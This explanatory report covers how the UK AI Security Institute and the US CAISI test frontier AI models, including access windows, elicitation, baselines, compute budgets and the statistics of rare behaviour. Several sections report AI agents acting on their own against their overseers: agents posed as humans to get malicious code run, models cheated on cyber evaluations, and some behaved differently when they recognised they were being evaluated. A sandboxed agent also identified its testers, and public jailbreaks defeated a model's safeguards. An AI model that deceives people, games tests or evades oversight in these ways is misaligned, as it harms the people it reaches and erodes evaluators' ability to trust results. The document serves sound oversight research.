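# Accumulated testing experience in government AI safety institutes

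## The institutes and what experience could mean

Since late 2023, two government bodies have tested frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day), often before release. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards and measurement agency of the US Department of Commerce. Both need the consent of the companies whose models they test, and neither can block a release. By mid-2026, each had run several dozen tests or examined several dozen models. The number of tests is much easier to establish than whether the repetition has improved either body's judgment, or whether officials could use that judgment in an emergency.

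### The UK AI Security Institute

The British institute grew out of a team that the government began assembling in mid-2023. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, recalled in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that the science department had one AI researcher when he arrived that June. He described the first year's work as building "state capacity", by which he meant people in government who could assess the risks of AI empirically and inform policymakers.

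Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. That month, at the international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, 11 countries and the leading developers agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations. Pre-deployment tests, in which an outside body evaluates a model before the developer releases it, had begun by February 2024, according to the institute's list of milestones. The technology secretary announced the institute's present name, the AI Security Institute, on 14 February 2025 in a speech, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*.

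The first results that the institute published came from tests of publicly available models in April 2024, and they covered four areas that have stayed at the centre of its work:

- cyber misuse, i.e. how far a model can help with an attack on computer systems or carry one out
- chemical and biological misuse, where the concern is knowledge that would help someone make a weapon
- autonomy, which includes a model's ability to do AI research, copy itself or evade attempts to control it
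- safeguards, the training, filters and monitoring that developers add to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks.

Testing safeguards means trying to defeat them. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a New York Times reporter's visit to the AI Security Institute in May 2026, where four experts tried to trick a chatbot into giving instructions for making anthrax. When the chatbot refused, they turned to a custom algorithm. The institute now also lists alignment (whether systems behave as intended), human oversight of AI systems, influence on people's views and the resilience of society among its research areas.

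The institute reports its findings to ministers and to developers, who may strengthen their safeguards. Unlike a regulator, it does not approve or ban models, as Eastern Eye pointed out in *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI* (August 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to compel companies to share models and that changing this would require legislation. In August 2026 the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary system but declined to rule out a statutory one, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

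### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The American body also dates from November 2023, when President Biden's executive order on AI led to its creation within NIST as the US AI Safety Institute. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* describes the renaming as part of a change of emphasis under the Trump administration. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after an executive order of late September 2026 told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, the order for now defines the new term as the same technologies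 that the old one covered, so the new name alone does not change what the centre tests. Most of the public record uses CAISI.

Its remit partly overlaps with the British one. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons." Autonomy is not among those examples. The centre also assesses systems from rival countries, including for possible backdoors (hidden means of access or control), a task not mentioned in the British institute's description of itself.

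OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements with the centre since 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* says developers frequently supply versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, so that evaluators can see what a model is able to do, including what its safeguards would normally block. The agreements do not give the centre the power to approve models. Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* that the centre lacked permanent legal standing when the May agreements were signed, because Congress had not passed any of the draft bills that would have granted it. The White House finalised a wider framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, which is also voluntary. CBS News reported in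 September, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, that the administration had not published it.

The two institutes share some experience. They signed an agreement on joint testing in April 2024, and late that year they jointly evaluated OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release.

### How large the record is

UK AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, an overview of two years of testing, in December 2025. The trade association techUK, in *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), said it was based on over 30 models. Ministers gave the same figure before and after the report. Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, gave "over 30 models" on 28 October 2025, and Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, repeated it on 28 April 2026. The Department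 for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026) still wrote "more than 30" in its annual report in July.

Testing continued during those months. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces a House of Lords debate of 16 June 2026 in which a minister said the institute had access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release. The Indian Express article *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported that the institute later tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release and was working on Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October. The "over 30" that officials repeat is therefore best read as a minimum, and the true total is probably higher.

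CAISI instead counts evaluations. NIST announced on 5 May 2026 that the centre had completed more than 40, including some on models that were still unreleased. The late-November version of NIST's page on the centre gives no newer total.

Neither number is a count of pre-deployment tests. The British figure includes open-source models, which an evaluator can download after release without the developer's help. NIST placed its figure directly after a sentence about evaluations before release, assessments after deployment and other research. One model can also account for several evaluations, e.g. if a team tests it before and after release, so 40 evaluations may represent far fewer than 40 models. Adding the two figures together would presumably count the joint tests of 2024 twice.

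Outsiders cannot correct the count themselves. When a member of Parliament asked which other developers had given the institute early access to their latest models, Narayan replied in January 2026 that the government does not give "a running commentary" on models under test. Even an exact list would be a weak measure of experience, because a team that has run one familiar test forty times has arguably learned less than a team that has worked on ten different problems.

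### Four things that people call experience

**Stored tools and data.** Software, test tasks, logs and results remain after the people who made them leave. UK AISI's main tool is Inspect, a software framework for building and scoring tests, which it made public in 2024. A companion collection holds more than 200 ready-made evaluations. The institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* introduces a guide to the rest of its testing setup, including how to run untrusted code safely and keep an audit trail of calls to a model.

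The code is the easiest part to observe, because anyone can download it, count its contributors (more than 240 for the core package) and see who relies on it. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, dropped its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect. But the institute released the guide so that others would not have to start from zero, and a newcomer can now have the same tools without having tested anything. The data are less open, because the *Frontier AI Trends Report* presented aggregated results.

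A new model's score is hard to interpret without baselines, which are earlier models' scores on the same tasks. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well in cyber tests as closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months. The institute needed results from repeated testing to make this comparison. Outsiders can check for baselines by looking for publications that report the same tests across successive models, and by comparing the institute's ranking of models with those of independent evaluators. An institute that changes its tasks with every model may have no usable baseline, even if it has tested many models.

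**Practised procedures and working relations.** Staff who have been through many tests know whom to call at a company, what terms its lawyers will accept and when to halt a run. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a September 2026 letter in which Henry de Zoete, the director of UK AISI, referred to the "trusted relationships" that let it test a range of important models. Evidence of such relationships includes signed agreements, developers' own accounts of the collaboration, and the dates on which evaluators and the public each received a model. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* introduces accounts published by Anthropic and OpenAI.

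According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the White House asked developers that same month to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had reviewed them, and access returned after 17 days. UK AISI's good relations with companies evidently did not protect its access against a request from the developers' own government.

Some experience is judgment held by individual testers. A tester who has worked with many models may suspect, before she can prove it, that a low score reflects poor elicitation (the prompting, tools and computing budget used to bring out the most a model can do) rather than a lack of ability. This kind of knowledge is the most interesting for a crisis and the hardest to see from outside. The best evidence of it would be dated predictions later compared with results, which would show the testers' calibration, or how well their stated confidence matches how often they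 are right. Another check would be to give several testers the same incomplete evidence and see whether they reach the same conclusion and whether it is sound.

Both checks need the institutes' cooperation, and even a parliamentary committee has had trouble arranging a meeting. On 7 September, the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that it had requested a meeting in July but received no confirmation until that week.

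Good judgment among individual testers also does not guarantee institutional judgment, which is an organisation's ability to reach sound conclusions from incomplete evidence, beyond what its written procedures dictate. For example, an institute may employ excellent testers whose doubts never reach the person who signs the advice.

### The claim and the opposing claim

The claim examined here is that repeatedly testing weaker models prepares officials for a crisis with stronger ones. Official statements come close to making this claim. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) quotes Narayan as saying in December 2025 that the government was building scientific capability to understand AI systems "as they evolve, not after the fact". The UK government's factsheet *AI Security Institute* (2025), published the same month, puts continuous evaluation first among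 the government's actions to manage emerging risks, among which it lists rapid and transformative effects on society and national security.

Besides good tests, the claim depends on four conditions, and it fails if any one of them is not met. Testers must gain skill through practice, and that skill must still apply to stronger models. The people and records must still be in place when the crisis comes. Whoever makes the decision must hear the advice in time and give it weight.

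The opposing view is that repetition produces routine and false confidence. Staff learn to complete the test, and a long series of tests without a disaster leads officials to expect the same from the next one. Some of UK AISI's record fits this view. In December 2025 the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* stated that no model in the institute's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. Eight months later the institute disclosed that agents (models that act on their own over many steps) running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken unrequested and potentially harmful actions. The Indian Express reported that one agent created fake online identities and posed as a human while seeking approval to run malicious code on a live website. In July the institute had also reported that models had cheated in all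 of its cyber capability evaluations, so some stored scores may not measure what testers thought they did.

However, the December statement was not a forecast, as the government said at the time, and the report urged continued tracking of early signs of autonomy. The August episode can also be read as supporting the first claim. According to Eastern Eye, researchers stopped the exercise involving Mythos after around an hour and said they had not encountered the behaviour before. They could recognise it as new only because they knew how earlier models had behaved.

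The public evidence from this episode shows that the institute detected an unfamiliar behaviour, but not that experience had helped it anticipate or prevent that behaviour. Narayan called the work "routine cybersecurity testing", and that routine gave the agents a way to reach real people and organisations. The agents' actions failed, and the institute identified no resulting harm.

### What counts as an acute crisis

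An acute AI crisis is a situation in which someone must decide within hours or days, on incomplete evidence, whether to stop, restrict or keep running an AI system. That person may be a company executive, a minister or a president. Neither institute can block a release or compel access, so it would ordinarily advise the person deciding.

The definition would include the discovery that agents had escaped a developer's control and that an unknown number were active in outside networks. It would also include the discovery, shortly after a release, that a model's safeguards against helping with a biological weapon did not work. It excludes a gradual rise in dangerous capabilities, however serious, because officials have time to commission more tests. It also excludes an incident that is already over when the government hears of it, unless the same system is still running elsewhere.

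Decisions on this timescale do happen. In the Lords debate of June 2026, a peer said that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to act.

An ordinary test differs from such a situation in ways that affect what testers can learn. They choose the tasks, know which model they have, and can usually repeat a run that gave an unclear result. The August episode was urgent and unexpected, but the researchers were still running the exercise and could end it themselves. They did not have to persuade a company to shut down a product, or a minister to accept the consequences, based on an hour's evidence.

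The British government has only recently begun to plan for that harder case, after more than two and a half years of model testing by UK AISI. On 12 October 2026 Narayan announced that the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre, among others, would "develop robust ways" to respond to and contain incidents involving AI agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The work is also to cover support for the people affected, The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports.

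## How a pre-deployment test runs and what a short access window allows

An institute's findings on an unreleased model are most useful during the access window, the time between its first access to the model and the last point at which its findings can affect release. In late 2024, UK AISI and CAISI (then called US AISI) jointly tested and published technical reports on two models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. Newer models have long since overtaken both, but the reports record how the testers worked and what they had no time to do.

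### Agreement and preparation

A test starts with a voluntary agreement, and a government can seek to renegotiate its terms. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the May 2026 agreements build on earlier partnerships, which the parties renegotiated to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan.

The agreement also affects what each side sees of the other's work. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of its first year, UK AISI asked for guarantees that developers would not log its tests, and it did not want to reveal its full methods to them. It gives every developer and exercise a code name, and only staff on a named list have access. This protects commercial secrets but probably also slows the spread of lessons between testing teams.

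UK AISI does as much as it can before the model arrives. Staff write, review and approve the experiments, along with a draft of the report and the kinds of headline claim they expect to make. The institute compares this to preregistration, the practice of fixing a study's design before collecting data. Final prompts and settings have to wait, because they depend on the model.

Earlier tests help most directly at this stage, because a team that already has approved tasks, scoring rules and results from older models can start measuring on the first day. But the team can prepare only for behaviours someone thought to look for, so it still has to find time within the access window to investigate unexpected ones.

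### What the developer hands over

UK AISI asks for both the version of a model that the developer intends to release and a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests and so reveals abilities that refusals would hide. The institute also asks to switch other safeguards on and off, to fine-tune the model (train it further on particular tasks), and to talk regularly with the developer's evaluators.

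In 2024, US AISI and UK AISI tested o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but did not get the final version of either. Their version of o1 lacked some of the protections planned for release, and their joint test of it did not cover safeguards (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They did test Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards. US AISI found that publicly available jailbreaks (inputs designed to get around safeguards) worked in most cases against the version it tested, and UK AISI found that it could routinely defeat the safeguards. Both institutes noted that a developer may have other defences against misuse.

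Testers later gained access to more of the development process. Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations, early safeguards and data from its classifiers (the filters that detect harmful requests), according to Ticong (2026) in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Anthropic changed some of its defences as a result. A tester who gets access only in the last week can find the same weakness too late for the company to fix it.

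Looser safeguards also make testing more dangerous. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute gives models access to the open internet and disables some safety filters to find out what the models can do. In July 2026, agents being tested under these conditions acted against real people and organisations.

A developer may still be changing the model while outsiders test it, and the 2024 reports warn that an updated version could produce different results. UK AISI has considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which are available earlier and resemble the model the company will release. This would give testers more time, but the institute had no settled way to decide how similar the two models must be.

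### Tasks and elicitation

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) set out the sequence that they followed for Claude 3.5 Sonnet once they had access:

1. Staff ran preliminary tests on a development set of tasks and read the results by hand, looking for faults that had held the model back.
2. They adjusted prompts and test environments to remove those faults.
3. They ran the full set of tests.
4. They reviewed the results, corrected a small number of bugs and wrote the report.

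The development tasks are separate from the scored ones because a tester who tunes prompts on the scored tasks will overestimate the model.

In many of the tests, the model worked as an agent. The testers' software sent it the task, a description of its tools and a record of the steps so far. The model proposed an action, and the software carried it out on an isolated virtual machine, added the result to the record and repeated the cycle. In CAISI's cyber test of o1, an attempt failed if the model had not found the answer after 100 messages.

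UK AISI tested cyber skills with "capture the flag" challenges, in which the agent must break into a system and retrieve a hidden string of text. It used 47 challenges, 15 public and 32 private. Most required the skills of a technical non-expert or an apprentice, and only two required an expert. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the suite has since grown to 95 tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed an average of 71.4% of those at expert level.

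Elicitation changed the results considerably. In CAISI's biology test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet without tools scored well below human experts on most groups of questions. With a programming tool and standard biology software, it scored slightly above the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. CAISI achieved this by running trials, reading the logs and correcting the setup where the agent kept making the same mistakes. UK AISI found that its agent had sometimes solved a cyber task but submitted the answer in the wrong format because the prompt was ambiguous. The automatic scorer would have counted these attempts as failures.

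The o1 test needed more repair because the early version that OpenAI supplied had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. Staff adapted the agent software and ran the full set of tests, but problems remained, so they went back to the development tasks and then ran the full set again. A tester who had never seen a model fail in this way might have accepted the first scores. But the second run used time that staff could have spent exploring the model, and UK AISI, which had tried only one agent design, concluded that it could not assess the upper limit of o1's cyber capabilities.

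Manual work is the easiest to cut in a short access window. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed a cyber task, UK AISI's experts sometimes gave it hints or edited its steps to find the least human help it needed to succeed. This is closer to how a criminal would use a model than an unattended run is. The institute wrote that more time for such probing of o1 would have yielded more insight.

Some behaviours may not appear in a short test. Before using its Mythos Preview model more widely inside the company in 2026, Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing whether the model behaved as intended. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic acknowledged the most concerning behaviour emerged only later, in monitored use. Anthropic was worried about long tasks on networked systems, which are hard to reproduce in a day.

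### Comparison with earlier models and with people

Each institute also ran its tasks on models that were already public and reported those scores for comparison. The main results appear in US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, and the non-expert cyber scores are in the technical reports. The cyber figures count a task as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of ten attempts.

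| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Best reference model | o1 | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI: 40 public cyber challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK AISI: cyber, technical non-expert level | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK AISI: cyber, apprentice level | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| CAISI: improving a machine-learning model (100% = best human result) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
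| UK AISI: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK AISI: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The clearest new finding was that o1 solved three cryptography challenges that no reference model had solved. Otherwise it performed about as well as models already available to the public, or somewhat worse. This comparison is more useful than the scores themselves to an official deciding whether a release adds to existing risks.

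Many of the differences in score are small given how few tasks were used. CAISI reported a standard error of eight percentage points for o1's score of 45%. UK AISI's apprentice-level score for the upgraded Sonnet was 36% on 14 tasks in the first report and 46% on 13 tasks in the second, which is consistent with the model solving five tasks and then six. A single task can therefore move the score by several points, and testers who must finish in days cannot easily add dozens of well-made tasks.

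Comparisons with people were even rougher. For the public cyber challenges, CAISI used the time the first human team needed in the original competition, which it called a noisy measure. Both institutes spent far less on running the models than they would have paid a person for the same work. They warned that the results might understate what the models could do with more attempts or better agent software.

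### The report to the developer and the public

The institutes shared initial findings with Anthropic and OpenAI before each release. They published their findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet four weeks after its release and those on o1 after 13 days, so people outside the companies and governments could judge the release decisions only afterwards. UK AISI withheld its biology results in both cases.

Both reports call their findings preliminary and state that readers should not take them as a judgment on whether a model is safe or appropriate for release. The o1 report gives o1's apprentice-level score as 46% in the introduction but 36% in the results section and summary. The testers might have caught this discrepancy if they had had more time for checking.

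The 2024 reports did not become a regular series on the American side. A list of CAISI's announcements on NIST's website runs to mid-2026. It includes evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but its last named pre-deployment test of an American model is that of o1.

### How long testers get

In both joint reports, the institutes described their testing time only as a "limited period of access", without giving the number of days. They wrote that a longer period could have broadened their findings and changed their conclusions, and they planned more extensive tests after release.

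UK AISI's own planning figures give a better idea of what different windows allow. It described three tiers of testing:

- Automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. The institute has low confidence that they reach the limit of a model's abilities.
- Standard tests take one to two weeks, and add elicitation tailored to the model, new attacks on its safeguards and some work by experts.
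- Elevated tests can take several weeks, with full expert testing and sometimes studies of how much the model helps real people with a task.

When a result in one tier is worrying, testers move to the next. A one-week window therefore leaves time for the automated tests and perhaps a hurried report. If those tests miss a dangerous ability, nothing prompts testers to do the slower work that might have found it. UK AISI listed such false negatives among its open questions and described the tiers as an ideal it had not yet reached.

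For 2026, it is easier to establish whether UK AISI had access to a model before release than for how long. It tested GPT-6 Astra before release, but the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given it Mythos 5.1, which came out on 1 September. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* reports this as the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, but notes that TNW had not verified the account. If the account is right, the institute had no time to test Mythos 5.1 before release, whatever it had learned from the model's predecessors.

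### The US order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asked US agencies to design a voluntary framework for access to frontier models. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues describe the process in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a law firm's guide to the order. Agencies had 60 days to develop classified tests of a model's cyber capabilities, with a classified threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides after consulting other officials whether a model crosses the threshold and becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days, down from 90 in a draft of the order, before releasing it to selected "trusted partners". The order expressly rules out using its provisions to create a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

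Thirty days is a maximum, and a company can offer fewer or none. By UK AISI's planning figures, a full month would be enough for automated and standard tests, but probably not for elevated tests as well. Public accounts do not make clear whether the benchmarking happens during the 30 days or before them. The threshold covers only cyber capabilities, so a model with ordinary hacking skills and dangerous knowledge of biology would presumably not qualify.

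In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch errors. She proposes that federally funded research centres act as independent assessors. She concedes that this would take extra time and resources, but considers it manageable because the centres already have secure facilities and technical staff. The extra time matters more under the 30-day limit, because any days spent on a second opinion might come out of the testing.

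A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the administration had finalised the framework, but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. CBS News reported in September that the text was still unpublished. It had probably not appeared by 9 October either, because the Federation of American Scientists was still criticising the lack of a public definition of covered models and of criteria for choosing trusted partners. Outsiders therefore know the longest access period the order allows, but not how the government uses it.

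### What a small computing budget hides

A fixed access window also limits how much work a model can do on each task. Evaluators usually cap this work in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports what happened when the institute raised the cap. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) dates the briefing to 3 July.

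On its narrow cyber tasks, success rose steadily with the token budget. About 8% of the tasks went unsolved until models had a budget of at least 10 million tokens, and some solutions took up to 50 million. The institute also estimated each model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the most capable models, this horizon was roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million.

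Long tasks need more tokens, so a low cap cuts them off first, and the model appears to lack the ability when it has only run out of budget. Newer models also gain more from a larger budget than older ones do. Over the past year, the upward trend in cyber horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. An institute that kept its old cap to keep results comparable with earlier ones would increasingly underestimate both the latest model and the speed of progress.

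There was already a hint of this in the o1 test, where CAISI observed that o1 kept solving more challenges as the number of messages rose, after the other models had largely levelled off. Its score was therefore what the 2026 briefing calls a lower bound.

More computing does not raise scores on every test. On a benchmark of health questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual computing budget. UK AISI thinks the gains are largest where an agent can check its own work, e.g. by running code. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes some apparent limits to the test's rules, such as rules that keep the model from using extra computing effectively, and recommends reporting capability across a range of budgets instead of a single score.

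UK AISI now tests at several budgets and is trying to predict the results of large-budget runs from smaller ones. Without a reliable way to do this, a short access window constrains testing. Separate attempts can run at the same time, given enough computing power, but a single long attempt cannot be split up because each step depends on the one before.

### What ten clean runs can prove

Rare behaviour raises a different problem. Suppose that testers run a model ten times and it never does the thing they fear. If the true rate of the behaviour is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of this result is

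*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

With ten runs, *p* is about 0.26. The testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, that the model misbehaves more than about a quarter of the time, but not that it misbehaves in one run out of five.

| Clean runs | Highest rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| about 300 | 1% |
| about 3,000 | 0.1% |

The same arithmetic applies to abilities. In the first test described in the 2024 reports, the older version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed a cyber task called "my first pwnie". In the second test, the same version solved the task once in ten attempts, while o1 failed all ten. A model with a true success rate of 10% has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row, so chance alone could explain both failures. Changes to the agent software between the tests may also have contributed.

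In a more serious case, Ticong reports that agents in UK AISI's July 2026 tests took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). At that rate, a test of ten runs would have had a 43% chance of showing no unauthorised actions. This figure is rough because the runs involved more than one model and 17 of the 19 actions came from Mythos 5.

Three hundred runs are feasible within a few days if each is short. They would use up to 750 million tokens at 2.5 million each, but the total could reach 15 billion at 50 million each. Someone also has to check whether the runs were clean. Reading every transcript at 15 minutes each would take one person 75 hours, so testers would have to rely partly on automated review, which can also make mistakes. If the developer supplies a new version of the model halfway through, the earlier runs are evidence about a different system, and the count arguably starts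 again.

Testers with only a few days must therefore choose between a few long runs, which are better for finding out how much a model can do, and many short ones, which are better for setting an upper bound on how often it misbehaves. Experience may help them choose, because someone who has watched similar models fail has a better idea of where to look. But it does not reduce the number of clean runs needed to support a claim that a behaviour is rare. Even after 300 clean runs, the behaviour could still occur once in a hundred tasks, which would mean 10,000 incidents a day for a model that carries out a million tasks daily.

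## What repeated testing leaves behind: tools, baselines and trend lines

A new testing body could use much of UK AISI's published software, but it would have no private test tasks, no record of how earlier models performed on them, and no measurements of how well or how fast skilled people do the same work.

### Software that a newcomer can download

UK AISI released its testing framework, Inspect, in April 2024 and has since added tools around it. Its publications index, *Updates on AISI's work*, lists a toolkit for running agents in isolation (August 2025), a library for experiments on controlling AI agents (October 2025) and tools for analysing transcripts of agents' work (2026). Another tool, optstop, continues a test while the result is uncertain and stops once the estimate is precise or stable enough. It should help testers divide limited computing power among many tasks.

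The order of these releases probably follows the problems that testers met, some of which were in UK AISI's own defences. In April 2026 the institute reported that staff had placed an open-source agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite the staff's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred a human operator's identity and reconstructed a timeline of some of the research. A newcomer who copies the code still has to find out which precautions fail in practice, unless the institute publishes its failures, as it did here.

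### Private tasks and human baselines

Developers can train on public tests, deliberately or by accident, so a model may do well on tasks it has effectively seen before. Both institutes therefore keep some of their tasks private. In April 2026 CAISI assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model (one anyone can download and run). In the developer's own results, it matched American models about two months old, but on CAISI's tests, some of them private, it performed like one about eight months old.

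CAISI had committed to its set of tests beforehand, so it did not pick the ones on which DeepSeek V4 did badly. One of the private tests, PortBench, requires a model to rewrite a program in another programming language. DeepSeek V4 scored 44% on it and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 60%, but on a well-known public set of science questions they scored 90% and 91%. This does not show that DeepSeek trained on test questions, since developers can also choose which benchmarks they report. Either way, an official with only the developer's figures would have thought the model more advanced than CAISI did.

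UK AISI has private question sets in biology and chemistry, each with over 280 open-ended questions. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares models' answers with those of experts who have doctorates or equivalent experience. The experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. The best model's biology score was up to 60% higher than theirs, or about 61%. Without the human figure, an official might take 61% for a mediocre result.

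Some baselines need laboratory work. UK AISI uses a ten-point scale to judge whether a model can write usable instructions for an experiment. A score below five means the instructions lack an essential component. The institute then had some of the instructions carried out in a laboratory to check that the scale measured how usable they were. A newcomer could copy the scale but would have to arrange laboratory work to check its own private tasks.

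Human measurements are scarcest for the hardest tasks, which take people longest and matter most for judging the newest models. For its main set of cyber tasks, UK AISI has timed experts on just over a third and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports only a few human timings for the six longest tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours. Timing three experts on each of the six would take at least 144 hours of skilled work.

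### What two years of results showed

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* is the fullest public account of what the institute's stored results contain. Staff usually ran each task ten times per model, averaged the success rates and plotted the best score so far against the models' release dates. Some of the main changes were large:

| Test | Early result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks at apprentice level | under 9% (late 2023) | 50% |
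| Software tasks that take a person over an hour | under 5% (late 2023) | over 40% |
| Simplified steps towards self-replication | under 5% (early 2023) | over 60% |
| Biology questions, compared with experts | 40% below (2022) | up to 60% above |

UK AISI warned that these results from controlled tests might not carry over to real conditions. The self-replication figure, for example, comes from 11 of 20 simplified tasks, and success on them does not mean that a model could copy itself across the internet undetected. Other known biases lead to underestimates of capability or progress. The institute did not give models as much computing as they could use, and it often could not fine-tune them. For some models from before 2025, it tested a later version but plotted the result at the original release date, which makes the older models look better than they were and progress look slower.

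The stored transcripts also let staff investigate questions that nobody had in mind when the tests took place. For the report, they used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 old transcripts for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test. They found no model reasoning openly about sandbagging, though a few models recognised that they were being evaluated and acted differently. A new institute could not run this search for models that developers have since withdrawn. The search could have missed sandbagging that a model did not write down. The institute later discovered cheating in its cyber tests, which is a reason to search the archive again.

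One finding went out of date quickly. In December 2025 the institute reported that frontier models still struggled with realistic multi-stage cyberattacks, but in April 2026 it reported that a model had completed one.

### Cyber task lengths: one measure through time

UK AISI tracks progress in hacking by the time horizons of the most capable models. In November 2025 it estimated that these task lengths were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. If a length doubles every *d* months, it grows in a year by a factor of

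2^(12/*d*).

The November estimate therefore implies growth of about 2.8 times a year, and the February estimate about 5.9 times.

The November figure appears to cover models since early 2023, while the February figure starts in late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Some of the apparent acceleration between the two may therefore come from the choice of starting date. The estimate still moved in the direction the institute had indicated, since the *Frontier AI Trends Report* had called eight months an upper bound.

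When UK AISI left out any single model to check how much the newer figure depended on it, the result was between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The institute also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months over the same period from the results of METR, a non-profit that measures similar horizons in software engineering. The two organisations' results show almost the same rate on different tasks, although both curves are based on a small number of models.

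Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both of UK AISI's trends by a wide margin. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, under a cap of only 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt under the same cap, and the sixth on every attempt once staff removed the cap. The institute wrote that it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated jump or part of a new, faster trend.

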